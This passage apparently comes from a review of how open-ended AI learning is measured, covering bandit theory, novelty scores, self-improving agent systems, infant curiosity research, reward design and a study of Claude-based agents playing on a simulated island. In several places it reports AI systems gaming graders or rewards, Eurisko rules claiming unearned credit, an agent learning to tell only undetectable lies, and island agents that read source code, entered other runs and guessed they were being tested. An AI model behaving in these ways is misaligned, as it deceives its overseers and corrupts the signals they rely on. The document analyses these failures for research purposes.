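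They propose measuring how much an agent has to know to do as well as it does. Their theory covers bandits, which are problems where the agent repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, and its choices don't change the situation. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) The bit-equivalent of a level of reward ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it:

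B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward of A is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's choice. I(θ; A) is their mutual information, which measures how closely the choice depends on the facts.

Suppose one of 1,000 boxes contains a prize worth 1 point. Opening a box at random earns 0.001 points on average and requires no information. Earning 0.5 points on average requires at least 2.8 nats, and finding the prize every time requires 6.9. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, and a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

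With 1,000 fixed options, the bit-equivalent can never exceed the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9 nats, whatever the rewards are. To act on everything it knows, the agent only has to name one option, and ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out any of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even if the boxes contained numbers with endless decimal places, so that opening one revealed an infinite amount of information, almost all of it would be useless for deciding which box to open next.

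Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent's bit-equivalent, averaged over its steps so far, keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. An environment with infinitely many boxes doesn't always meet this definition. If the boxes' average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent after T steps is at most log T, or 13.8 nats after a million steps.

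Their "insatiable" bandit does meet the definition. It has an endless row of switches. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of them, and its reward is the sum of their values plus random noise. The values are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. Turning on an untested switch loses 1 point on average, but once the agent knows a switch's value, it can leave the switch off if it is harmful, so each known switch is worth about 0.083 points per step on average. Every 12 switches the agent learns about therefore add about 1 point to what it can earn per step, and there are always more to learn about.

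Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, fails here. It draws a random guess at the facts, in line with the evidence so far, and acts as if the guess were true. In any such guess, infinitely many untested switches look good, so the algorithm tries to turn them all on. Limiting it to the first 100 switches prevents it from ever using the rest. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the agent can keep improving if it starts with a few switches and considers more as it learns, although someone has to choose when to add them.

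The bit-equivalent handles the juggling robot well, since tricks that earn no reward don't increase it. But it reintroduces the reward function, which an agent without a fixed task wasn't supposed to need. It also ignores variety, so learning about the millionth switch counts as much as learning about the first, though few people would regard it as a new kind of achievement. And, as Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge, a bandit can't represent how real robots change their surroundings as they act. For now, their definition is more useful for showing that an environment is too simple than for measuring a robot's progress.

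### Practical measures and how to inflate them

Researchers who want a number today mostly use simpler measures, the simplest being a count of skills or milestones. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores each new skill as a piece of code, which makes its skills easy to count. A fixed list of milestones eventually runs out, while an open list is easy to pad with near-duplicates such as "open the blue drawer" and "open the red drawer". Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, point out that nothing guarantees that Voyager's library is as small as it could be.

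A better count would include only skills that save work later. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) offers a test for new concepts that applies equally well to skills. Storing the new item and using it to solve a family of tasks must take fewer resources in total than solving the tasks without it. Suppose ten tasks each take 50 lines of code. If a 30-line skill for opening any container reduces each to 20 lines, the total falls from 500 to 230. The new item must also let the system solve some tasks that it couldn't solve before with the same amount of searching. A system that sets its own tasks could still inflate its count by choosing ones that suit the skills it uses most, so somebody else should choose the tasks.

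Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in simulations, often has no tasks at all. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, score simulations by how their pictures change. A network called CLIP, trained on images and their captions, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and two pictures are similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, write the score for the picture at time T as:

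novelty(T) = 1 − the highest similarity between picture T and any earlier picture

A picture's novelty is one minus its similarity to the earlier picture it most resembles, so if its similarities to three earlier pictures are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, its novelty is 0.05. Kumar and colleagues searched for the simulation with the highest average novelty and found grid-based worlds that keep changing much as Conway's Game of Life does.

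CLIP's similarity scores match human judgments more closely than a comparison of individual pixels would. But a simulation that slowly drifts through different colours might score well without producing anything lifelike. The score also depends on how often the program records a frame. Baid and colleagues recorded 256 frames per simulation, and average novelty was only about 0.05, probably in part because each frame looks much like the one before. Recording fewer frames would be an easy way to raise the score.

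A single score can miss variety that a person would easily see. Baid and colleagues tried two methods, one that jumped between very different patterns from one round of the search to the next and one that developed its patterns more gradually. The methods had similar average scores, 0.052 and 0.049, because the score compares only pictures from the same simulation. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) makes the broader point that a set of discoveries can be very diverse by one description and nearly uniform by another. Using several descriptions would help, but the designer still has to choose them.

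Transfer to held-out tasks is harder to fake. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents on automatically generated racing tracks and laser-tag arenas, then tested them on Formula 1 circuits and human-designed arenas. An agent that had only learned tricks specific to its training levels would probably do badly on these tests.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the task during a search helps, by measuring transfer to a new task. The system evolved programs that write reward functions for a four-legged robot. The search judged each program by how well the robot learned to walk from its rewards, and the held-out test was jumping. When the search put a gradually larger obstacle in the robot's path, all five runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the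 same. The average jumping score was 0.365 with the growing obstacle and 0.306 with the unchanged task. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each condition had only five runs.

People write held-out tests for open-ended learning in advance, so a robot that learned something nobody had thought to test would get no credit for it.

A language model can judge things that nobody listed in advance. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed OMNI, which uses a language model to pick out tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. They reason, as do Hughes and colleagues, that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing has absorbed much of what people find interesting. Such a model could be used to recognize that opening a red drawer after a blue one isn't a worthwhile task for the robot.

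The judge may also run out of ideas or favour whatever sounds exciting. Baid and colleagues asked Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, to watch each simulation and propose a bold new direction for it. In a run that began with "a flower", the model's last four proposals all repeated the word "fragment". A larger model would probably do better, but an agent that describes its own tasks could still learn to describe dull ones in exciting terms, just as a model can learn to get high scores from any other grader without doing better work. A judge trained on existing writing may also undervalue an idea whose use nobody has seen yet.

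### Systems that generate their own challenges

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, generates tasks along with agents to try to keep the tasks from running out. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It then makes slightly altered copies of its obstacle courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and trains a walker on each. From time to time it tries walkers on one another's courses. A walker that learned an odd gait on one course may be the best starting point for another, the kind of unplanned step Lehman and Stanley had in mind.

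POET chooses its own courses, but its designers wrote the walking reward used to score every course. They also set the limits on difficulty and decided what a course could contain, so POET will never begin to reward a different skill, such as swimming, however long it runs. Cao and Yang likewise criticize POET's standards for novelty and solvability because its designers set them.

Other systems change how they improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) describes one. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program and can also rewrite itself. In its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure decided what to improve next.

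The search begins with one simple hyperagent and keeps every working version in an archive. At each step it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. The parent writes a modified copy of itself, and the system tests the copy on a set of tasks. The tasks included coding, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and designing rewards for robots.

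Some of the changes that hyperagents made, such as adding a lasting memory and a way to track performance, improved their process for making further improvements. To check that these changes were useful in general, Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics build agents for grading mathematical proofs. The evolved hyperagents did this better than the original hyperagent, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is a good use of transfer because it tests the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the original tasks.

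People still chose the tasks and how to score them. In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change the tasks, the scoring, the rule for picking parents, or the underlying language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve as well. For writing scientific papers, where no benchmark exists, one AI reviewer scores all the writers for a while. Meanwhile, rival reviewers evolve, and the system tests how well they predict real decisions to accept or reject papers. If a rival predicts these decisions better than the current reviewer, it replaces the current one, and the system deletes every score the old reviewer gave.

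Deleting the scores is necessary because 60 points from a lenient reviewer isn't equivalent to 60 from a strict one, but it leaves the search without a continuous record of progress in writing. Iacob and colleagues can name the best writer under each reviewer, but they need a fixed panel of outside judges to compare writers from different periods. The panel's acceptance rate rose from 21.8% with the ordinary method to 40.5% with theirs. The panel consists of AI reviewers, which may miss some of the same flaws as the reviewers that guided the search.

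AI reviewers can also be too lenient towards AI-written papers. To counter this, the system gives new reviewers credit for rejecting papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, which produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work. This rule assumes that most of those papers deserved rejection. If the AI writers became very good, it would penalize reviewers for correctly accepting their papers. The system relies on the fixed set of human decisions to keep its reviewers accurate, so people still supply the final standard here too.

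### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

In July 2026, Cao and Yang argued that two gaps separate all such systems from open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use, as people did with negative numbers and entropy. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when it may be useful mainly for problems that nobody can state yet.

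They rank systems by how much they can change for themselves:

| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer within a given framework | Ordinary chatbots |
| 1 | Improve its answers repeatedly using a fixed check | AlphaEvolve, theorem provers with a proof checker |
| 2 | Add some concepts of its own within a field that people set up | DreamCoder, AI co-scientists |
| 3 | Invent concepts and revise its own standards | None |

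AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and improve programs, and an automatic evaluator scores each program. DreamCoder solves programming puzzles, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, and saves them as functions for later puzzles.

Mathematics is a hard test for this argument. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems, in some cases with computer-checked proofs. Cao and Yang's ranking would put much of this work on level 1, which seems too low. The rules of a proof language are fixed, but they let anyone define new kinds of object and prove things about them. The checker can then verify theorems about objects its programmers never imagined, so the vocabulary can grow even when the verifier is fixed.

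Researchers could use Cao and Yang's own test to measure whether AI provers are inventing useful concepts. They could delete the definitions a system introduced and count how many of its later theorems it could no longer prove with the same amount of computing. If the number were large, the vocabulary gap would be closing, at least in mathematics. A proof that settles a conjecture isn't enough to show that a prover has invented a useful concept, because the proof may combine existing ideas in a new way.

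A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving. A system that counted verified theorems as progress could keep proving sums like 2 + 3 = 5 with larger and larger numbers forever. AI systems that settle famous conjectures avoid this problem because mathematicians have already spent years deciding which questions matter.

Letting a system revise its own standards is risky, as Cao and Yang illustrate with two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. The Automated Mathematician searched for interesting concepts by making random changes to small programs. Lenat later concluded that much of its apparent creativity came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its rules for judging what was worth pursuing. Some of the rules it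 produced did well by getting themselves credited with successes they hadn't caused.

Level 3 may also be an unfair standard for a single system. Cao and Yang accept that human scientists cope with the verifier gap partly by following many different hunches and finding out later which concepts were useful. An individual mathematician who invents a concept can't be sure of its value either. A fairer test would be whether other researchers, human or AI, use a system's concepts on their own problems. That could take years, so a system that needs a signal sooner will have to rely on a quicker estimate, such as how much a concept shortens existing proofs. Cao and Yang recommend correcting such estimates whenever real results arrive, because a system that optimises the estimate itself may end up like Eurisko.

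## Attempts to reproduce human-like development

Children keep finding new things to learn, although nobody gives them a reward function or defines progress for them. Some researchers have therefore tried to build a machine that starts like a child and develops, instead of specifying an adult's abilities one by one. They have to work out where a child's goals come from and what could take their place in a machine.

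### The child machine

Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the Turing test, guessed that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program could be fairly simple. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause doesn't have to wait for a random mutation to fix it.

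The teacher would use rewards and punishments much as reinforcement learning does. But Turing thought this could be only part of the teaching, because rewards carry little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment gives the pupil roughly one yes-or-no answer. Finding an unknown ten-digit number this way takes at least 34 answers, while a pupil who understands speech only has to hear the number once. Turing's example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by playing Twenty Questions and is hit each time the answer is "no".

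Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, through which the teacher could give facts and orders in some language. Rewards would teach the machine to obey orders in that language, and after that it would need far fewer rewards. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Robots whose tasks nobody knows in advance

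*Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) turned a similar idea into a research programme. It proposed designing a body and a general learning program, switching the robot on, and then raising it, whereas engineers usually start with a task, design a way of representing it, and program the robot to do it. As with the household robot, nobody knows this robot's tasks in advance. It has to form its own representations, learn while it acts, and master simple skills before the ones that depend on them, such as holding a pen before writing.

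*The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a page about Weng's research, adds that the "skull" must stay closed throughout learning. In a robot, this means the designer can't reach inside to adjust whatever isn't working.

One early prototype was a robot called SAIL. After a person had pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could find its own way through similar places using two cameras. It also learned to recognise and reach for toys that people had shown it. SAIL had no built-in task, but it still depended on a person for its reward. When it explored by itself, a minder encouraged or discouraged it by pressing a "good" or "bad" button.

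Weng and colleagues expected this approach to be easier than programming each ability separately, because they thought the principles of development were simpler than the world a robot has to deal with. As evidence that such principles exist, they cited an experiment in which researchers connected young ferrets' optic nerves to the brain's pathway for hearing. The ferrets learned to perform visual tasks with the part of the brain that normally handles sound. This is good evidence that one learning process can serve different senses, but it reveals much less about what makes a ferret want to look at something. A robot without a human supervisor needs a substitute for that motivation too.

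### What infants and adults choose to learn

Learning progress is a natural candidate, since it kept simulated agents away from noisy televisions. Researchers have tested whether people follow it too.

In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues studied what holds the attention of eight-month-old infants. A shape appeared in the centre of a screen and then reappeared in one of four places. Depending on the sequence, it went to its favourite place every time, 80% of the time or 60% of the time. The researchers calculated how much each appearance would change the expectations of an ideal learner:

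information gain = the sum, over the four places, of new × log₂(new / old)

Here "old" and "new" are the probabilities of a place before and after the shape appears. Each place starts at 25%, and if one appearance raises a place to 40% and lowers the others to 20%, the gain is about 0.08 bits. Much later, an appearance might raise the most likely place only from 85% to 86%, a gain less than a hundredth as large. Infants looked longer when there was more to learn, and they tended to look away when they had little left to learn from a sequence.

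Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found in *The Goldilocks Effect* that infants were most likely to look away when events were either very predictable or very surprising. This may be because infants learn little from things that are already familiar or too complex to make sense of.

de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, tested 60 children again at the age of three and a half. A flexible curve based on how closely each infant's looking had followed information gain accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ. But the straight-line analysis that the researchers had registered in advance found no reliable relationship, and the link was clear only in the most curious third of the sample, which was 20 children. This is far too little to conclude that curiosity makes children more intelligent.

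Infants can only look or look away, whereas adults can choose what to practise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues gave 382 adults four guessing games. In each game, players saw a cartoon monster and guessed which of two foods it liked. Three games followed rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answers were random. After trying all four, players freely chose which game to play 250 times. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test and the others to play whatever they liked.

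They then modelled how attractive each game was to each player:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the player's score over the last 15 guesses in that game, and LP is the change in score between the earlier and later guesses among those 15. The weights w show how much each matters to the player. For more than 70% of players, this model explained the choices better than one using the score or the progress alone. Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games. Only 35% of those who mainly chose games with low scores did, because they spent more time on the random game.

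The weight on progress averaged only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations of about 0.6. Some people sought progress, while others ignored or avoided it. The researchers didn't assign anyone to follow progress, so the people who did may have been better learners for other reasons. In a later experiment, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found that adults stayed longer where they were learning faster, but that novelty also influenced where they went next.

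The exact signal is uncertain too. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that a common formula for learning progress is flawed because it doesn't use the absolute size of a change. It also argues that new experiments are needed to tell the different versions apart.

The outside goal of preparing for a test made people try harder, but it also led some of them to struggle with a random game that nobody could learn. Of the 196 players told to prepare, 88 mastered all three learnable games, compared with 52 of the 186 who could play as they liked. But the players told to prepare also spent 37% of their choices on the random game, compared with 23% for the others.

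### Inventing a goal

Choosing among four games is much simpler than inventing a fifth. An agent can use learning progress to rank the goals it already has, but that wouldn't have produced a goal like Gareth Wild's, which was to park in every space in a supermarket car park.

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) studied how people invent goals. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and proposed a single-player game and a way to score it. The researchers collected 98 games and translated each into a short program, in effect a reward function, that scores a record of the player's actions. One program might count the throws that start on the rug and end with a ball in the bin.

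The games shared many parts. Of the 126 kinds of building block in the programs, the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the kinds appeared only once. People also used common sense about objects, proposing to throw balls and stack blocks but never to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then wrote a system to invent more games. It learned to score programs on 89 features by comparing the human games with randomly damaged versions of them, and it searched for programs that scored well but differed from one another. 100 people then rated the results. New games of the same general types as the human games did about as well on all seven measures, including fun and creativity. Games of types that no participant had proposed seemed less human-like and less fun to watch. One of them combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no obvious reason. Recombining familiar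 parts therefore produces good variations, but less reliably produces new kinds of games that people would want to play.

Participants in the study were asked for games with scores, so they were unlikely to propose goals such as "become a better friend". The results therefore can't show how many everyday goals could be written as programs.

Children's play raises a further difficulty for reward design. *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* (Chu and Schulz, 2020) reports three studies in which four- and five-year-olds took on needless costs when they played, such as making a simple task harder than it had to be. *Play* (Schulz, 2025) loosely defines play as the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs. A robot that loses a point for every extra step would soon learn not to behave like this. Chu and Schulz contrast their account with the view that play is an efficient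 way to gather information, but the two may fit together over a longer period, since a child who hops to the door may learn something about hopping, even while learning nothing about the door.

### Rewards from the world

A designer who wants a machine to develop like a child has to decide what will motivate it. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents will increasingly learn from long streams of their own experience instead of from human data. They expect rewards to come from measurable effects in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, could receive rewards based on the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A neural network could select and combine these measurements, and the user's feedback would adjust it when the results were unsatisfactory.

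Rewarding an agent for measured results can reinforce a good idea that a human judge would have rejected. But a step counter is still a proxy, and an agent could raise the count by persuading the user to attach it to a dog. The user's feedback would correct this if the user noticed, but the user is less likely to notice a subtler trick or one by a more capable agent.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, objects that being able to adjust a reward doesn't help if every available setting is bad. In his view, nobody yet knows of a family of reward functions that contains even one safe choice for a very powerful agent.

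### The rewards people are born with

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that the human brain has something like a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. It also includes social drives that can lead to compassion and respect for norms. He thinks most researchers who connect neuroscience with AI study how the brain learns from these rewards and neglect the rewards themselves, which he places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Reinforcement learning textbooks have the same imbalance, with a few paragraphs on what to reward and hundreds of pages on how to maximise reward.

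A reward that penalises lying illustrates his main worry. The penalty can only apply when something detects the lie, so it is a penalty for getting caught. If a checker catches nine lies in ten and the agent learns to recognise the kind it misses, the best policy is to tell only lies of that kind, provided lying otherwise increases reward. Even if the checker catches every lie in training, the agent may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

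Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Almost every reward that designers use is behaviourist. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they are based on prediction error or learning progress, which depend on the agent's internal predictions.

People's social drives also seem to depend on their thoughts. Someone can feel bad about a sick friend in another country, even when alone. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to detect other people when they are physically present, using cues such as faces and voices. The detector stops learning when nobody is there, but still responds to thoughts about people. If it kept learning, the brain would gradually learn that an absent friend's suffering has no unpleasant consequences and can be ignored.

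This would be useful to copy if it is right, but Byrnes presents it as a hypothesis that needs much more experimental evidence. Human drives are also an imperfect model, since plenty of people lie when they expect to get away with it. And a reward based on an agent's thoughts is still a proxy, so hard training could teach the agent to think in ways the detector misses. Pausing some of the learning, as the brain may do, could reduce this risk, though Byrnes says it creates other problems and he has no complete solution.

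Evolution produced human drives through an enormous search, in effect solving a version of the optimal reward problem that Sorg described. Designers can't repeat that search, and they would probably want agents kinder than the average human.

### Why people learn to drive so quickly

Byrnes justifies his interest in the brain by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. He says a person needs little instruction and about a week of practice, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion.

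Commenters on the essay replied that this leaves out most of the human effort. A learner driver has spent more than a dozen years watching cars and moving around in the world, with a visual system that evolved over far longer. Early motorists did things that would now shut down a self-driving project, and engineers have since spent a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers. One commenter pointed out that a new immigrant who speaks neither English nor Welsh can't pass the British theory test, and that this has nothing to do with the person's reward function.

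The commenters seem right that if a designer wants a robot to learn as fast as a teenager, giving it more prior experience may matter more than giving it better innate rewards. But experience and good road signs would also help a callous driver, so they don't explain why the teenager usually cares about not running people over, which is Byrnes's main question.

Another view is that human writing already gives designers much of what they need. People have written vast amounts about curiosity, kindness, games and ambition, so a language model that learns to continue that writing might pick up human motives along with facts, without anyone writing a reward for them. Another comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* similarly suggests that training on text gives a model many potential behaviours, and that later reinforcement learning selects among them. Text would then serve as the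 "unemotional" channel that Turing wanted, on a much larger scale than he was likely to have expected.

An obvious objection is that people have also written a great deal about cruelty and fraud, and that describing a motive is different from having one. One way to investigate this is to give such a model a body but no task, and observe what it does.

### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at MIT to reproduce human-like development in AI agents. The agents, all called Eko, ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the language model Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent controlled a body on a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. The island had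 no score and no way to win.

Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours alone on the island. The researchers restarted the model and restored the island every hour, but each agent kept a folder containing a diary, notes on what it had learned and any programs it had written. The opening message was just "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

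The agents built towers, climbed, tested the island's physics, and arranged cubes into letters, clocks and constellations. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, the same agent built a heart in memory of the ring. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point. Another agent never climbed onto a platform and spent 25 consecutive sessions drawing on the ground, a different figure each time.

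The agents also set standards for their own success. One wrote a program to juggle two blocks, decided that it had worked, and built a monument to the achievement. It then tried for 50 cycles, and the program counted 50 successes in 2.4 seconds, even though a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that its program had mostly been grabbing the blocks back just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. An agent that cared only about its recorded count would have had no reason to do this.

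Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with four features that scholars associate with play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and lightly held goals. They don't claim that the agents enjoyed themselves. Another model, Claude Opus 5, rated runs on each feature without knowing which model had produced them. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, though Opus 5 is also a Claude model.

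### What they learned

After their 30 hours, the agents attempted four goals that nobody had mentioned before. Each agent had one hour per goal, in a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents with the same model and instructions, but empty memories, attempted the same goals.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
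| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and nobody built fewer than 5 |

The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had already learned this. Some of their advantage was a head start, because at least one new agent learned it during its hour.

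The model's weights never changed, so any lasting improvement had to be in the agent's memory files. Cloos and colleagues tested this by deleting every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory and running the original and edited versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, but its scores on the other goals didn't change significantly.

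Another agent had discovered and noted that a block goes much higher when thrown mid-jump. Removing that note increased the time it took to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But the agent also got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable. The researchers hadn't known that jumping throws worked. An AI coding model had added the rule when it wrote the simulator's code.

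False beliefs lasted as well as true ones in the agents' notes. One agent had noted that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that towers should be built by throwing. When the researchers deleted this note, its towers became significantly taller. The agent that never climbed had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless and advised its future self not to waste time on it. Agents rarely deleted anything from their notes, so a careless experiment in the first few hours could limit what they tried for the rest of the run.

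These deletions are strong evidence that the notes mattered, though they cover only three agents chosen by the researchers. The comparison with new agents is less informative about play. It shows that 30 hours of experience helped, but no group spent 30 hours following instructions to practise or to explore systematically, and such a group might have learned more.

### How much came from the prompt

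The main agents had a file that described them as naturally curious and easily bored, and said that they loved exploring and learning. An agent that reads this and then explores may simply be following instructions.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full description to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These agents did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

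The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered more than the description of a curious character. With only five runs in each of these groups, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between the models looks too large to be chance. The list of activities might favour Claude somewhat, because the researchers based it on what they saw agents do and used Claude to apply it.

Removing the character file left several hints in place. The automatic message still told agents to do whatever they wanted, which discourages stopping and implies that they want something. The blank notes file came with instructions to record techniques and hypotheses, including what evidence would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which gives an agent a good reason to run experiments. The name "Spire" also suggests something to climb. A stricter test would use an empty folder and plain names like "object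 7", and let the agent stop when it wanted to.

The agents may also have guessed that someone was watching. In early runs, before the researchers isolated them properly, some agents read the island's source code or entered other runs. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Isolation removed those clues, but a language model could still suspect that a small island with twelve cubes is a test of its behavior.

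### Development or reuse

Much of what the agents did clearly came from human writing. Nothing on the island could have taught them about Orion, basketball or Christmas trees. Their motives may have come from human writing too, since a model trained on thousands of stories about castaways and explorers can predict fairly well what a curious character would do next.

But human text can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had also learned from huge amounts of it and played much less. The difference could come from the later training that shapes a model's character, from the model's abilities, or from the coding assistant around it. The experiment can't separate these causes, but its results fit the suggestion that text supplies many possible motives and later training determines which ones appear. If so, designers still have to choose a reward, because that later training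 usually relies on one.

The agents learned things they couldn't have read anywhere, such as the route up the Spire and the effect of a jumping throw. This satisfies part of what Weng and colleagues asked for, since the agents learned while acting and nobody had built in the four goals. It doesn't satisfy the requirement that a robot form its own representations. The agents started with language, arithmetic, programming and a good grasp of physical objects, most of which a child has to acquire first, and they recorded their discoveries in English.

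The gains also show only that the agents knew their island better, not that they had become better at learning, because all four tests took place on the island where they had spent their 30 hours. The long runs give little sign that the agents' goals became more ambitious. One of the busiest agents spent most of its second 15 hours arranging the same few objects into patterns, a different one each hour. The researchers had introduced the hourly restarts because agents that ran for longer became less active and often fell into idle loops.

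Testing the agents on a second island with different physics would help distinguish development from reuse. Researchers would first delete every fact specific to the first island from the agents that had played there. If these agents still learned the second island faster than new agents did, they would have learned something about how to explore. Comparing them with agents that had spent the same 30 hours on assigned exercises would then show whether the play itself had helped.
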